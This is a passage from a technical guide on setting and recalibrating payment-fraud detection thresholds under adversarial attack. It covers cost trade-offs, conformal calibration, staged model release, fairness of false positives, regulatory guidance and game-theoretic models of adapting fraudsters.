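| 0.10 | 2% | 90% | 45% | 72% | 19,960 |

Raising the FPR to 2% catches 320 more frauds but adds 14,970 false positives, about 47 for each extra fraud caught. The change saves $64,000 and costs $74,850, so the institution loses $10,850 a month.

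Stopping at 1% works better. It catches 200 more frauds and adds 4,990 false positives, about 25 for each extra fraud caught, for a net gain of $15,050. Moving from 1% to 2% adds 83 false positives for each extra fraud caught, more than twice the 40 that these costs justify. A team that compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that it should leave the threshold alone.

The attack makes a lower threshold more attractive because lowering it catches more additional fraud than it would otherwise. Without the attack, moving to 2% would have raised recall from 80% to 90%, catching 200 more fraud cases, with 75 additional false positives for each one.

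Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give an equivalent rule for the ROC curve, which plots recall against FPR. Lowering the threshold moves the detector to the right along the curve. It pays to continue for as long as the slope is greater than

*c*(1 − *b*) / (*Lb*),

where *b* is the share of all payments that are fraudulent. For the example detector, this is (5 × 0.998) / (200 × 0.002), or about 12.5, so each additional percentage point of FPR has to raise recall by at least 12.5 points. Between 0.5% and 1% the slope is 20, and between 1% and 2% it is 6. This version of the rule works even with uncalibrated scores, since it uses only measured recall and FPR. The recall figure has to be current, however, and during an attack the late disputes make it look too high.

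The next table shows the monthly gain or loss from moving straight to an FPR of 2% at other costs.

| Cost of a missed fraud | False positive costs $2 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | +$2,060 | −$42,850 | −$117,700 |
| $200 | +$34,060 | −$10,850 | −$85,700 |
| $500 | +$130,060 | +$85,150 | +$10,300 |

The move pays only if a missed fraud costs at least 47 times as much as a false positive. Few institutions know that ratio precisely, since much of *c* comes from the chance that an annoyed customer stops using the card. Provost and Fawcett suggest working with ranges. If a missed fraud costs between $150 and $250 and a false positive between $4 and $6, an FPR of 1% is the best of the three choices across both ranges, so the team can choose it without knowing the exact costs.

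### What a lower threshold can't reach

A lower threshold forces the attacker to change more. The €95 headphone purchase at six in the evening scores 0.17, so it passes at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.12. Suppose the thief has to cut the purchase to €60 to pass. On the cost scale of Melo and colleagues, that takes about 3 more points, for a total of about 25 out of a budget of 30, and the thief gets €35 less in goods. Other frauds would go over the budget or no longer be worth committing.

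Lowering the threshold brings less benefit the further it goes. Between 1% and 2%, the number of false positives doubles, but recall on reworked frauds rises only from 39% to 45%. The detector still misses 440 of them, and some may score the same as ordinary payments. If 200 had the same spread of scores as honest payments, catching half of them would mean flagging half of all honest payments, or 4,990 for each fraud caught. At $5 per false positive, a single fraud would have to cost almost $25,000 to justify that.

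A low threshold isn't a barrier on its own, either: the attacks by Cartella and colleagues succeeded every time against a threshold of 0.192.

### Different thresholds for different payments

If a missed fraud costs the amount of the payment, the threshold should fall as the amount rises. With *c* at $5, the cost rule gives a threshold of 9.1% for a $50 payment, 2.0% for $240 and 0.5% for $1,000.

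Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system in use at Amazon that applies a threshold of this kind to orders. They reject the simpler method of multiplying the price by the probability of fraud, because it would send almost every expensive order to an investigator. In their version, the system investigates an order worth *v* when its probability of fraud reaches

(*vm* + *k* + *f*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

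Here *m* is the profit margin, *d* the share of the order's value lost if the order is fraudulent, *k* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer. With *m* = 10%, *d* = 90%, and assumed costs of *k* = $3 and *f* = $10, the threshold is 30% for a $50 order and 12% for a $500 order.

The formula includes no profit from an honest order that goes to an investigator, as if the customer always gave up. If the sale goes through after the check, the threshold becomes (*k* + *f*) / (*vd* + *f*), which is only 2.8% for the $500 order. Before using a rule like this, a team needs to know how many investigated honest orders still go through.

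Thresholds based on amount also favor thieves who make small purchases. The threshold for a $95 fraud is 5%, even if the thief plans ten of them. It is safer to set *L* to the likely loss on the card from this payment onward, which may be far more than the payment itself. Elkan's $20 benefit for refusing a fraud is a rough allowance for this.

Channels such as a website and an app may not need separate thresholds. If scores are calibrated in both and errors cost the same, one probability threshold suits both, though it will produce a higher FPR where fraud is more common. Separate thresholds are useful when fraudsters are attacking only the website, because the team can lower the website's threshold without flagging more of the app's customers. The fraudsters may then switch to the app, so the team has to watch both.

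When several detectors with separate thresholds check the same payment, their false positives can add up. Srivastava and Paul report that seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of clean traffic, together sent 47% to review. The researchers therefore set the limit on the combined score. Separate thresholds for different channels don't have this problem, because each payment is checked against only one.

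### An identity check instead of a block

When the score is in a middle band, the system can ask for proof of identity instead of blocking the payment. Suppose this check costs *a* for each honest customer and stops a share *h* of frauds, while blocking an honest payment costs *c* and a missed fraud costs *L*. To minimize expected cost, the system should start checking at a score of *a* / (*a* + *hL*) and start blocking at (*c* − *a*) / (*c* − *a* + (1 − *h*)*L*).

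If a check costs $1 and stops 90% of frauds, and a block still costs $5, the system should check payments with a fraud probability between 0.55% and 16.7% and block those with a higher probability.

For the example detector, this turns a loss of $10,850 a month into a gain of $42,630. Suppose the system treats payments above the old threshold as it does now and checks only the extra ones it flags at an FPR of 2%. It checks 14,970 honest customers, which costs $14,970, and stops 288 of the 320 additional frauds, which saves $57,600. The change loses money if a check costs more than $3.85 per honest customer. That cost includes sales lost when customers abandon the purchase, so the team should measure it in a trial.

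The check also has to stop thieves. If many of them control the victim's phone and *h* falls to 50%, the band shrinks to between 1.0% and 3.8%. The check does little against scams in which victims approve the payment themselves.

Some institutions send cases that score between two thresholds to human review. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) sets the upper threshold to limit the share of accounts above it that are innocent, and the lower one to limit the share of accounts below it that are fraudulent. Deng (2026) applied similar limits to payments in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* The system could approve payments automatically only if strong evidence showed that few approved payments were fraudulent, and block them automatically only if at most 5% of blocked payments were legitimate. On two sets of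 card and online payments, the evidence never justified automatic blocking. The 5% limit requires a precision of at least 95%, and the example detector's precision is only 24% even without an attack.

### Alert capacity

If analysts review every flagged payment, their time may limit the threshold more than the costs do. Provost and Fawcett write the limit as

recall × frauds + FPR × legitimate payments ≤ *K*,

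where *K* is the number of cases that staff can handle. Under attack, the example detector flags 6,110 payments a month at an FPR of 0.5%, 11,300 at 1% and 21,400 at 2%. A team that can review 10,000 has to stop at just under 0.9%, even though the costs favor 1%. In December, when honest purchases rise, the same staff can support only a higher threshold.

A review team can be overloaded even when its average workload is within capacity. In Deng's simulation on the IEEE-CIS online payments, analysts reviewed 24.1% of payments on average, but a team with capacity for 30% would have been overloaded 8.8% of the time. On a set of European card payments, the average was 46.0%, and a capacity of 50% was too small in 40.8% of the hours tested. A team should therefore test a new threshold on data from its busiest recent days.

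Checking a random sample of approved payments also takes analysts' time, though it can reduce the number of other payments they review. When Deng's analysts checked 5% of the IEEE-CIS payments at random, they reviewed 27.0% in total. Checking 10% provided more evidence for automatic approval and reduced the total to 23.2%, but checking 30% raised it to 37.6%.

Butler and colleagues compute a set of good settings in advance so that Amazon can switch between them when the number of investigators changes.

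### Setting the threshold from recent data

The most direct method is to try every threshold on recent labeled payments and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends this when a model ranks cases well but its scores aren't accurate probabilities. The software library scikit-learn includes a tool for it, with a card-fraud example where the cost depends on the payment amount. *SecureBank* (2025) assigned a cost of 1 to a false positive and 50 to a missed fraud, searched the validation data, then fixed the threshold before testing. The chosen threshold gave 34 false positives and missed 13 of 98 frauds. With so few frauds, each miss adds 50 to a total cost of 684, so a few different cases could have produced a different threshold.

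Choosing a target FPR requires only legitimate payments, which are plentiful. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, converts each model's scores to a scale on which every value stands for a particular FPR. On that scale 0.5 always means 0.1%, so a bank can keep the same settings for blocking, alerts and review when it replaces the model. This is especially useful after adversarial retraining, which can raise scores in general. The number of legitimate payments needed is about

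4 / (*r*²*F*),

where *F* is the target FPR and *r* the acceptable relative error. To set an FPR of 0.5% to within a tenth of its value, a team needs about 80,000.

Berlin tested the method on a public set of card payments. A target FPR of 0.1% produced 0.1005% on new data, and a target of 0.01% produced 0.0093%, though the second figure is based on only 13 flagged payments. The calibration and test payments came from the same two days, so the test doesn't measure drift. Berlin used logistic regression because the highest scores from boosted trees bunched together, which made it hard to set an FPR much below 0.1%. A team with a boosted-tree model should check for tied scores before promising a very low FPR.

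Conformal methods set a threshold with a guaranteed maximum FPR. For a maximum of 0.5%, a team could take 100,000 confirmed honest payments that the model did not train on, then flag a new payment only if at most 499 of them score as high or higher. If new honest payments resemble those 100,000, the chance of flagging one is at most 0.5%, whatever the model. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies conformal methods to phishing detection, notes that they select a threshold but do not improve the ranking of cases.

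Komarov (2026), in *Graph—Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control*, describes a fraud detector whose conformal component cut the average calibration error from 4.8% to 1.7% on corporate payments with simulated fraud rings added. Komarov also credits that component with improving the AUC, by 1.9 points in the abstract but only 1.0 in the detailed results. Rescaling scores without changing their order can't change the AUC, so any real gain must have come from something else in the design. The method also still requires someone to choose a threshold, in the form of an acceptable error rate.

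Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the guarantee to other errors, including the share of frauds missed. For *n* confirmed frauds, the team chooses the highest threshold for which

(frauds missed + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *α* is the largest acceptable share of misses. With 999 frauds and a limit of 20%, the threshold may miss at most 199 of them. The extra 1 in each part of the fraction allows for the next, unseen fraud.

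The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. In one of the paper's tests, on medical images with a target of 10%, the error rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits probably exceeded the target. The method also requires an error measure that never rises as the threshold moves in one direction. Precision can go up or down, so the standard guarantee doesn't cover it. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves an approximate guarantee for such measures, which may exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the calibration set grows.

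Evasion breaks the most important assumption, that new frauds resemble those used for calibration. If the team set the example detector to miss at most 20% of frauds before the attack, it would miss 44% after fraudsters reworked 800 of them. Adding recent reworked frauds to the calibration data helps, but someone has to identify them first.

Deng proved that no method can guarantee today's fraud rate from outcomes that have already arrived unless the team assumes a limit on how fast the rate changes. In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited payments were fraudulent, which put the fraud rate among automatically approved payments at no more than 1.906%, against a limit of 2%. Because the evidence was 15 days old on average, allowing for a rise of about 0.006 percentage points a day would use up the 0.094-point margin. An effective new disguise could raise the rate by more than that overnight.

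*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses repeated rounds of recalibration to handle cases where people respond to the model itself, and tests the approach on credit defaults. For payments, it seems sensible to update the FPR estimate from recent traffic every week or so, and to estimate recall separately, using a control group and the latest disputed frauds.

### Undetected fraud in the calibration data

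Recent payments labeled legitimate include some frauds that nobody has reported yet. Suppose a team calibrates on 100,000 such payments and sets the threshold to flag the top 500, for an FPR of 0.5%. If 100 of those 500 are frauds, the threshold flags only 400 legitimate payments, for a true FPR of about 0.4%. The threshold is therefore higher than intended, and the system catches less fraud.

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved that this is the usual result when the hidden frauds score higher than honest payments. If the frauds score low, as evasive ones do, the FPR can instead exceed its target. For payments the excess is tiny, because hidden frauds are so few. If all 100 frauds in the example scored below the threshold, the true FPR would be 0.5005%.

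Retraining can make unlabelled frauds distort the threshold more. A fraud that got past the old model had a low score, but a hardened model may score it highly. If it was never labelled as fraud, it counts as legitimate and pushes up the new model's threshold. Under attack, the example detector misses 880 frauds a month. If nobody reported any of them and the new model ranked them all at the top, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.5% would actually give about 0.41%. The relative error would be much larger for a target of 0.1%, where the true rate would be only about 0.01%.

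*Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, October 2026) measured the effect on a network of about 153,000 Ethereum wallets, some of them used for phishing. Bayram and Cordy trained a detector on wallets presumed legitimate and set its threshold to flag 5% of them. They then mixed fraud into both the training and the calibration data. The last column shows detection of fraudulent wallets camouflaged by links to the ten best-connected legitimate ones.

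| Fraud in the data | FPR | Camouflaged fraud detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.6% | 80.5% |
| Natural level, 0.8% | 4.3% | 85.6% |
| 5% | 3.4% | 68.2% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 39.0% |

With 10% fraud in the data, the false positive rate was at its lowest, but the detector missed most of the camouflaged fraud. It still caught every fraud of the three simpler kinds tested, so a team that checked only those would have missed the problem. Because Bayram and Cordy contaminated both sets of data at once, the results don't show how much of the loss came from the threshold and how much from the training.

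The same experiment on Reddit accounts produced no such loss. The classifier detected 65.5% of camouflaged accounts with clean data and 66.0% with 10% contamination. The natural level of contamination did no harm on the wallets either, and it was much higher than the share of undetected fraud in most payment data. The risk is greatest for teams that set a very low target FPR or calibrate on a small segment under heavy attack.

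Bashari and colleagues address this by having people inspect the highest-scoring calibration records, perhaps 50 of them, and remove only the confirmed frauds. Deleting every suspicious record without checking would also remove records of honest customers with unusual habits. The threshold would then be too low, and the system would flag more such customers than the team intended.

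## Comparing the options and releasing the change

A retrained model needs a new threshold, so a team under attack chooses among combinations of retraining and threshold changes. The comparison is fair only if the team does the work in the right order.

### The order of work

1. Retrain the model on recent payments, including adversarial examples. Train a second version on the same payments without them.
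2. Recalibrate both versions on payments from after the training period.
3. Reset the decision threshold for each version.
4. Attack both versions again, with the attack software set to the new thresholds.
5. Compare both with the live model on a later test period, counting frauds caught, false positives, alerts and total cost.

An attack run before step 3 tests a model that will not be deployed. If the new attack finds so many evasions that the team retrains the model again, the team must also repeat the later steps.

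The second version in step 1 shows how much of any gain comes from the adversarial examples and how much from fresher data. He, Han and colleagues used a similar control at Ant International in *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their program learns from real cases how fraudsters react to refused payments, then generates new sequences of fraudulent payments for training. For comparison, they added copies of real frauds to the training data instead. When the company's own transformer flagged the riskiest 2% of payments, the generated frauds raised its recall by 1.6 percentage points and the copies by 1.1. For XGBoost, the copies added 0.3 points and the generated frauds made almost no difference. A team using boosted trees could therefore credit its adversarial examples with a gain it would have got by giving ordinary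 fraud more weight.

### Why the old threshold no longer fits

Suppose retraining raises the example detector's scores overall, so that 0.8% of honest payments score above 0.20 instead of 0.5%. The system then stops 60% more honest payments, although nobody decided to make it stricter. Scores can also fall, as they did for some of the retrained loan models tested by Niewzwaag and colleagues.

Nobody can guess the right new threshold from the old one, because raw scores can be very unevenly spaced. In Berlin's test on card payments, a threshold of 0.02 gave an FPR of 0.1%, but reducing the FPR to 0.01% required a threshold of 0.9993.

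*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, corrects a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. After recalibrating, the team therefore still has to reset the threshold, which determines how far down that ranking to flag payments.

Teams often use one score for several decisions. Berlin gives the example of a system that blocks at an FPR of 0.1%, sends an alert at 1% and escalates at 10%. After retraining, the team has to reset every such threshold, along with the limits for identity checks and any hand-written rule that combines the score with an amount.

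### What each option costs

Suppose again that fraudsters rework 800 of the 2,000 frauds the example detector faces each month. At the old threshold, the retrained model catches 80% of ordinary frauds and 70% of reworked ones. With the threshold reset to an FPR of 0.5%, it catches 76% and 65%. A missed fraud still costs $200 and a false positive $5. In the last row, the fraudsters have found a new disguise for the same 800 frauds, and the retrained model catches only 25% of them.

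| Option | Frauds caught | False positives | Alerts | Monthly cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | 1,120 | 4,990 | 6,110 | $200,950 |
| Lower threshold, 1% FPR | 1,320 | 9,980 | 11,300 | $185,900 |
| Lower threshold, 2% FPR | 1,440 | 19,960 | 21,400 | $211,800 |
| Retrained, old threshold | 1,520 | 7,984 | 9,504 | $135,920 |
| Retrained, reset to 0.5% FPR | 1,432 | 4,990 | 6,422 | $138,550 |
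| Retrained and reset, new attack | 1,112 | 4,990 | 6,102 | $202,550 |

The original and retrained models can be compared fairly at an FPR of 0.5%. At that rate, the retrained model catches 312 more frauds and saves $62,400 a month, whatever a false positive costs.

Keeping the old threshold on the retrained model is the cheapest option in the table, but analysts would have to review 9,504 payments. If they can handle only 7,000, the team has to reset the threshold, which costs $2,630 more a month. The two options are close in cost, and the cost of a false positive is uncertain. If it is more than $5.88, resetting the threshold is cheaper even if analysts could review all 9,504 payments.

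An automatic identity check could avoid the capacity limit. The team would use the reset threshold for alerts and ask for proof of identity when a score falls between the old threshold and the new one. At the earlier figures of $1 per honest customer and 90% of frauds stopped, the team would check 2,994 honest customers and stop about 79 more frauds. The monthly cost would fall to about $125,700, lower than any in the table.

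The saving from retraining depends on how much of the fraud is disguised. Retraining lowered recall on ordinary frauds from 80% to 76%, so if fraudsters disguised fewer than about 8% of their frauds, the original model would catch more than the retrained one.

The value of retraining also depends on how long its advantage lasts. Against the new disguise, the retrained model catches eight fewer frauds than the original model caught before the change. It would have to catch 26% of the newly disguised frauds to match the original. Retraining saves $62,400 if the fraudsters take a month to find that disguise, but less than $15,000 if they take a week, which may not cover the cost of the work.

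### Releasing the model in stages

At first, the new model can score live payments while the old one still makes the decisions. The payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models this way alongside its challenger and principal models, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*. Within hours, parallel scoring can reveal missing features, slow responses or an unexpected number of high scores.

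A shadow test, in which the new model scores live payments but the old model still decides, gives one-sided evidence about fraud. If only the new model flags a payment, the payment goes through, and a later dispute may show that it was fraudulent. If only the old model flags it, the system stops the payment, and the outcome stays unknown unless the payment was in the control group.

Ant International dealt with this problem by temporarily letting payments through. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes a test on the company's small-business payments in which three models scored payments for eight weeks without intervening, so that any fraud could produce a chargeback. From August 3 to October 14, 2026, each model then made live decisions on its own random share of payments and could intervene in 0.5% of them. The first stage gives much better evidence about recall, but it's expensive during an attack.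 Doing the same with 10% of the example detector's payments would let through 112 frauds a month that the old model catches and cost $22,400.

Once the parallel scores look right, the new model can make decisions for perhaps 10% of traffic. Assigning each card to one model is better than assigning each payment separately. Otherwise, a thief could retry a declined payment and reach the other model.

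Few companies publish results from this stage. In a 30-day test, He and colleagues evaluated two production detectors retrained with frauds they had generated. When each detector flagged the riskiest 2% of payments, recall rose from 40.7% to 43.9% for one and from 41.8% to 44.6% for the other. Together they caught 393 more fraudulent payments, which prevented losses of $9,738, or about $25 per payment. The share of payments flagged stayed the same. If each extra fraud caught had required five more false positives, at $5 each, their cost would have cancelled the savings. The generator imitated fraudsters' habits and wasn't rewarded for fooling the detector, so the test is only indirect evidence for adversarial retraining.

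**Before the release, the team should set limits that trigger a return to the old model.** With 10% of traffic, the example detector should flag about 21 payments a day after retraining and the threshold reset. It would almost never reach a limit of 40 by chance, but a model with three times the intended FPR would exceed that limit nearly every day. If scores shift unexpectedly, the payment-scoring system in *PersonaAgent* (2026) halts the activation or restores the whole previous release. The old model and its threshold should be restored together, because the old model with the new threshold would have an FPR that nobody had chosen.

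The release procedure in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) checks the quality of incoming data immediately, since this doesn't require labels, but judges accuracy only from payments or other cases whose labels have arrived. After a rollback caused by corrupted data rather than poor performance, it normally blocks further retraining until the data recover, because a new model would learn from the same bad records.

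Sadeghian and colleagues tested this procedure on 13 streams of data. When retraining counted as no more than one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage improved the overall result on 11 of the 13. When retraining counted as more than that, the full procedure beat three simpler policies at once on only four streams, each time within a limited range of values. A trial delays the benefit of the new model, which is usually better than the old one. Keeping the example detector's new model at 10% of traffic for a month would forgo about $56,000 of the $62,400 saving. But the experiments gave every error the same weight, and a trial is most valuable when it prevents a sudden wave of false positives.

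*TRIDENT-Seq* gives reporting delays for April and May 2026. Of the fraud reports received by late October, 66% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90. It therefore makes sense to expand the release within days if the number of flagged payments looks right, but to keep the old model ready until the labels arrive. Running both models during the same weeks reduces the delay's effect on the comparison, since it affects both, but doesn't remove that effect if one model misses frauds that take longer to surface.

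A small trial also gives an imprecise estimate. A month at 10% of traffic would include about 200 frauds, so even if every outcome were known, the estimated difference in recall would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. A trial of this size would be enough to confirm the 16-point gain in the example, but not to detect a 4-point loss on ordinary fraud.

### Who bears the false positives

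The FPR can stay the same after retraining even if the false positives shift from one group of customers to another. Suppose customers over 65 make 10% of honest payments, and the original example detector flags 0.5% of honest payments in every age group. After retraining, it flags 1.4% of older customers' honest payments and 0.4% of everyone else's. It still produces 4,990 false positives a month, but 1,397 of them now affect older customers, up from 499.

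*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) measures such differences by dividing one group's FPR by another's. The ratio is 1 if an honest person's chance of being flagged doesn't depend on the group, a condition called predictive equality. In the example above, it rises from 1 to 3.5. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) uses the same ratio, and both papers study applications to open bank accounts. *FairGBM* (2022) describes a way to train boosted trees that balances the rates between groups while letting the bank block at most 5% of honest applicants. Refusing an application does more harm than refusing one payment, but the same measure works for both.

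After adversarial retraining, the model is most likely to wrongly flag people whose honest payments resemble the disguised fraud used in training. If many of the training examples had new delivery addresses or foreign recipients, the model may now flag people who have just moved house or who send money to relatives abroad. The team should compare how often each group's honest payments are flagged before and after retraining, then check again during the limited release. Setting a separate threshold for each group could also equalize these rates, but treating customers differently by age or nationality raises legal questions.

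The average also doesn't show whether the same customers are blocked repeatedly. The example detector's 4,990 false positives could affect 4,990 customers once each, or 998 customers five times each. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers who have had more than three declines on a card are 2.5 times less likely to use it again. Visa sells technology that reduces declines, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

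Older research by the payment-technology company Fiserv, reported in American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines*, found that monthly spending fell 15% on cards with two or more false declines in six months, compared with cards that had none. The affected cards had averaged about $2,100 a month, against $850 for cards without a decline, so a 15% drop is $315 a month. If the issuer earns 2% of spending, it loses $6.30 a month, or about $38 per decline if the effect lasts a year and the card had two. At that cost, far above the $5 assumed for the example detector, resetting the threshold would be clearly better than keeping the old one. Some of the drop may have happened anyway, because an unusually busy month makes a false decline more likely and spending then returns to normal.

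When comparing models, a team can count how many honest customers each one stops more than once in 30 days. It can also have a person review a customer's second alert, or ask the customer to verify their identity, instead of blocking the payment automatically.

Freezing an account does much more damage than declining a payment. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Consent Order* (2022) describes how, from September 2020, Bank of America used an automated filter with three indicators to reject fraud claims on prepaid cards for unemployment benefits and freeze the accounts without further investigation. Some people had no access to their benefits for months, and some faced eviction or lost their cars. The bank had acknowledged in an internal presentation that detailed reviews were needed but that the volume made them "unmanageable." It settled without admitting or denying the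 findings, and two regulators fined it a total of $225 million, according to the CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*.

In a separate case, the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts because of a faulty automated filter. Customers couldn't reach any of their money for at least two weeks on average. Wells Fargo (2025) announced that the CFPB's order ended in January 2025. Both cases show the danger of acting automatically on more alerts than staff can review when customers have no quick way to prove who they are. They concern crude filters and whole accounts, so they don't show what a slightly higher FPR on card payments would do.

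### What supervisors expect

In April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that validation generally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent business need may use the model earlier, with controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. An ongoing attack would presumably count as an urgent need, and releasing the model to 10% of traffic is one way to limit its use.

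Under the guidance, the amount of validation can vary with the scope of the change and the importance of the model. The guidance also calls for objective experts who are independent enough to challenge the developers, so the people who built the adversarial examples shouldn't be the only ones to judge the retrained model. A bank that buys its classifier still has to understand the design and monitor the results, even if the vendor withholds the code.

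The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and regulators won't criticize a bank solely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. Its definition of a model excludes fixed rules, so a threshold stored in a rules engine might not get formal review, even though changing it can affect as many customers as retraining. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency said in its own bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

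The EU's AI Act puts strict duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *Essential Services Spotlight*. An ordinary payment-fraud classifier therefore isn't high-risk under the credit-scoring provision. Another law firm, William Fry, says the exception doesn't extend to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, and stresses that classification depends on a system's intended purpose. A bank that also used its fraud score to decide whom to lend to could therefore lose the exception.

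These readings are based on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Lewis Silkin (2026), also a law firm, noted in May that the draft was open for consultation until June 23 and that the guidelines wouldn't be binding even once adopted. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the main duties for standalone high-risk systems have moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

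## What an adapting attacker can still do

Once a team releases a retrained model or a lower threshold, fraudsters have payments refused that used to succeed, and some of them change their payments again. Researchers have studied this continuing contest as a game, mostly with spam filters and lending models, and their results help show what a fraud team can expect.

### Anticipating the attacker's response

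Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tested a game between a spammer and a filter on email. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets past the filter and loses one point for each word added to disguise it. The spammer adds the most innocent-looking words first and leaves a message alone if disguising it would lose more points than it would gain. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages when they were undisguised, and all 481 when the spammer disguised them.

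The researchers then built a filter that expects this response. For each incoming message *x′*, it works out which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into *x′*, and adds up their probabilities:

*P*A(*x′* | spam) = Σ *P*(*x* | spam), over every *x* that the spammer would turn into *x′*.

If an attacker would turn many likely spam messages into *x′*, the filter treats *x′* as suspicious even if its words look innocent. Under attack, this filter missed only 93 messages, and its false positives fell from 2 to 0 among 2,412 legitimate emails.

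False positives fell because the filter is built on the assumption that spammers will disguise a message whenever doing so is worth the cost. A message that looks like undisguised spam is then probably legitimate. But the filter would let through undisguised spam from a careless spammer. That would be a serious gap in payments, where fraudsters vary in skill. The filter also relied on the spammer's exact costs, which no bank knows.

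Dalvi and colleagues next let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. The two never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became common in spam, so they no longer made a message look legitimate, and the spammer dropped them. Once they were rare in spam, they made messages look legitimate again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter that anticipated the spammer still beat the ordinary one in every round, so adapting was worthwhile.

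The same cycle could occur in payments. Suppose the headphones thief switches from €95 purchases in the evening to €80 purchases at noon. If the team retrains only on the latest frauds, evening purchases gradually look safe again, and the thief can go back to them.

### Making a disguise unprofitable

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) covers the case where the institution publishes its classifier first. People then change their data if they would gain more than they lose by doing so, and the institution can plan for this by making its requirements stricter.

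Suppose a shop approves orders from accounts with at least three earlier purchases. Faking a purchase costs a fraudster €15, and a successful fraud earns €60. Three fake purchases cost €45, so the fraudster makes €15. Requiring four raises the cost to €60 and removes the profit, but the shop then flags every honest customer with exactly three purchases. Honest people can sometimes respond to a rule too, as when a loan applicant pays off a debt. But an honest shopper doesn't know the shop's rule and won't buy something extra to satisfy it, so false positives are likely to be a bigger problem in payments.

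Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for a simple type of cost, in which a change that costs something in one direction is free in the other. Their example is buying books to impress a school admissions board. The attack costs used by Melo and colleagues don't fit this type, because raising and lowering the amount both use up points. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

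### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, asked what happens if an institution simply keeps retraining on whatever data its last model produced. If *D*(*θ*) is the data that appear while model *θ* is in use, each round chooses

*θ*ₜ₊₁ = the *θ* with the lowest average loss on *D*(*θ*ₜ).

They proved that this process settles on a single model if

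*εβ* / *γ* < 1.

Here *ε* measures how far the data move when the model changes, *β* limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves around the best model. The ratio limits the size of each change in the model relative to the previous one. At a ratio of 0.5, a change of 8 units is followed by one of at most 4, then at most 2, and the changes soon become negligible. At a ratio of 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, people do the opposite of whatever the model predicts, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

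Fraud probably fails this test. A fraudster cares whether a payment scores above or below 0.20, so a tiny change in the model can make a whole group of frauds move elsewhere. Boosted trees also lack the smooth loss that the proof requires. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates that the guarantee no longer holds if any one condition fails. The theory also assumes that the same model always provokes the same response, which stops being true when a criminal group buys better software.

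Once retraining no longer changes a model, the model is the best response to the frauds attackers devise to evade it, but it may still miss many of them.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining settles in a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. That result doesn't cover a typical fraud system either, but it suggests the same precaution as the spam experiment, which is to keep earlier disguises in the training data.

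### Attacks outside the trained range

Retraining protects best against changes like those in the training examples, which is why the example detector's retrained model caught only 25% of the frauds with a new disguise. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, measured the same weakness on images. They trained a second model, a verifier, to reject altered images that had fooled a classifier. Training used one attack, which could change every pixel slightly. They then tested the verifier against that attack, two unseen attacks with the same limit, and a third unseen attack that instead limited the total change to the image. In every test, the attacker knew how the verifier worked. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier.

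| Images | Attack used in training | Unseen, same limit | Unseen, different limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 57% | 57–58% | 96% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 57% | 56–57% | 95% |
| STL-10, larger photographs | 51% | 51% | 38% |

A new search method made almost no difference when the limit on the attacker's changes stayed the same, but attacks under a different kind of limit nearly defeated the verifier on two datasets of small images. The different limit also seems to have allowed a larger total change on those images, which may explain part of the result and why the verifier did better on larger photographs. For a fraud team, the equivalent might be a thief who switches cards after the team has trained only on changes to the amount and time. Testing another search method under the old limit would not reveal that weakness.

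### Features the attacker controls completely

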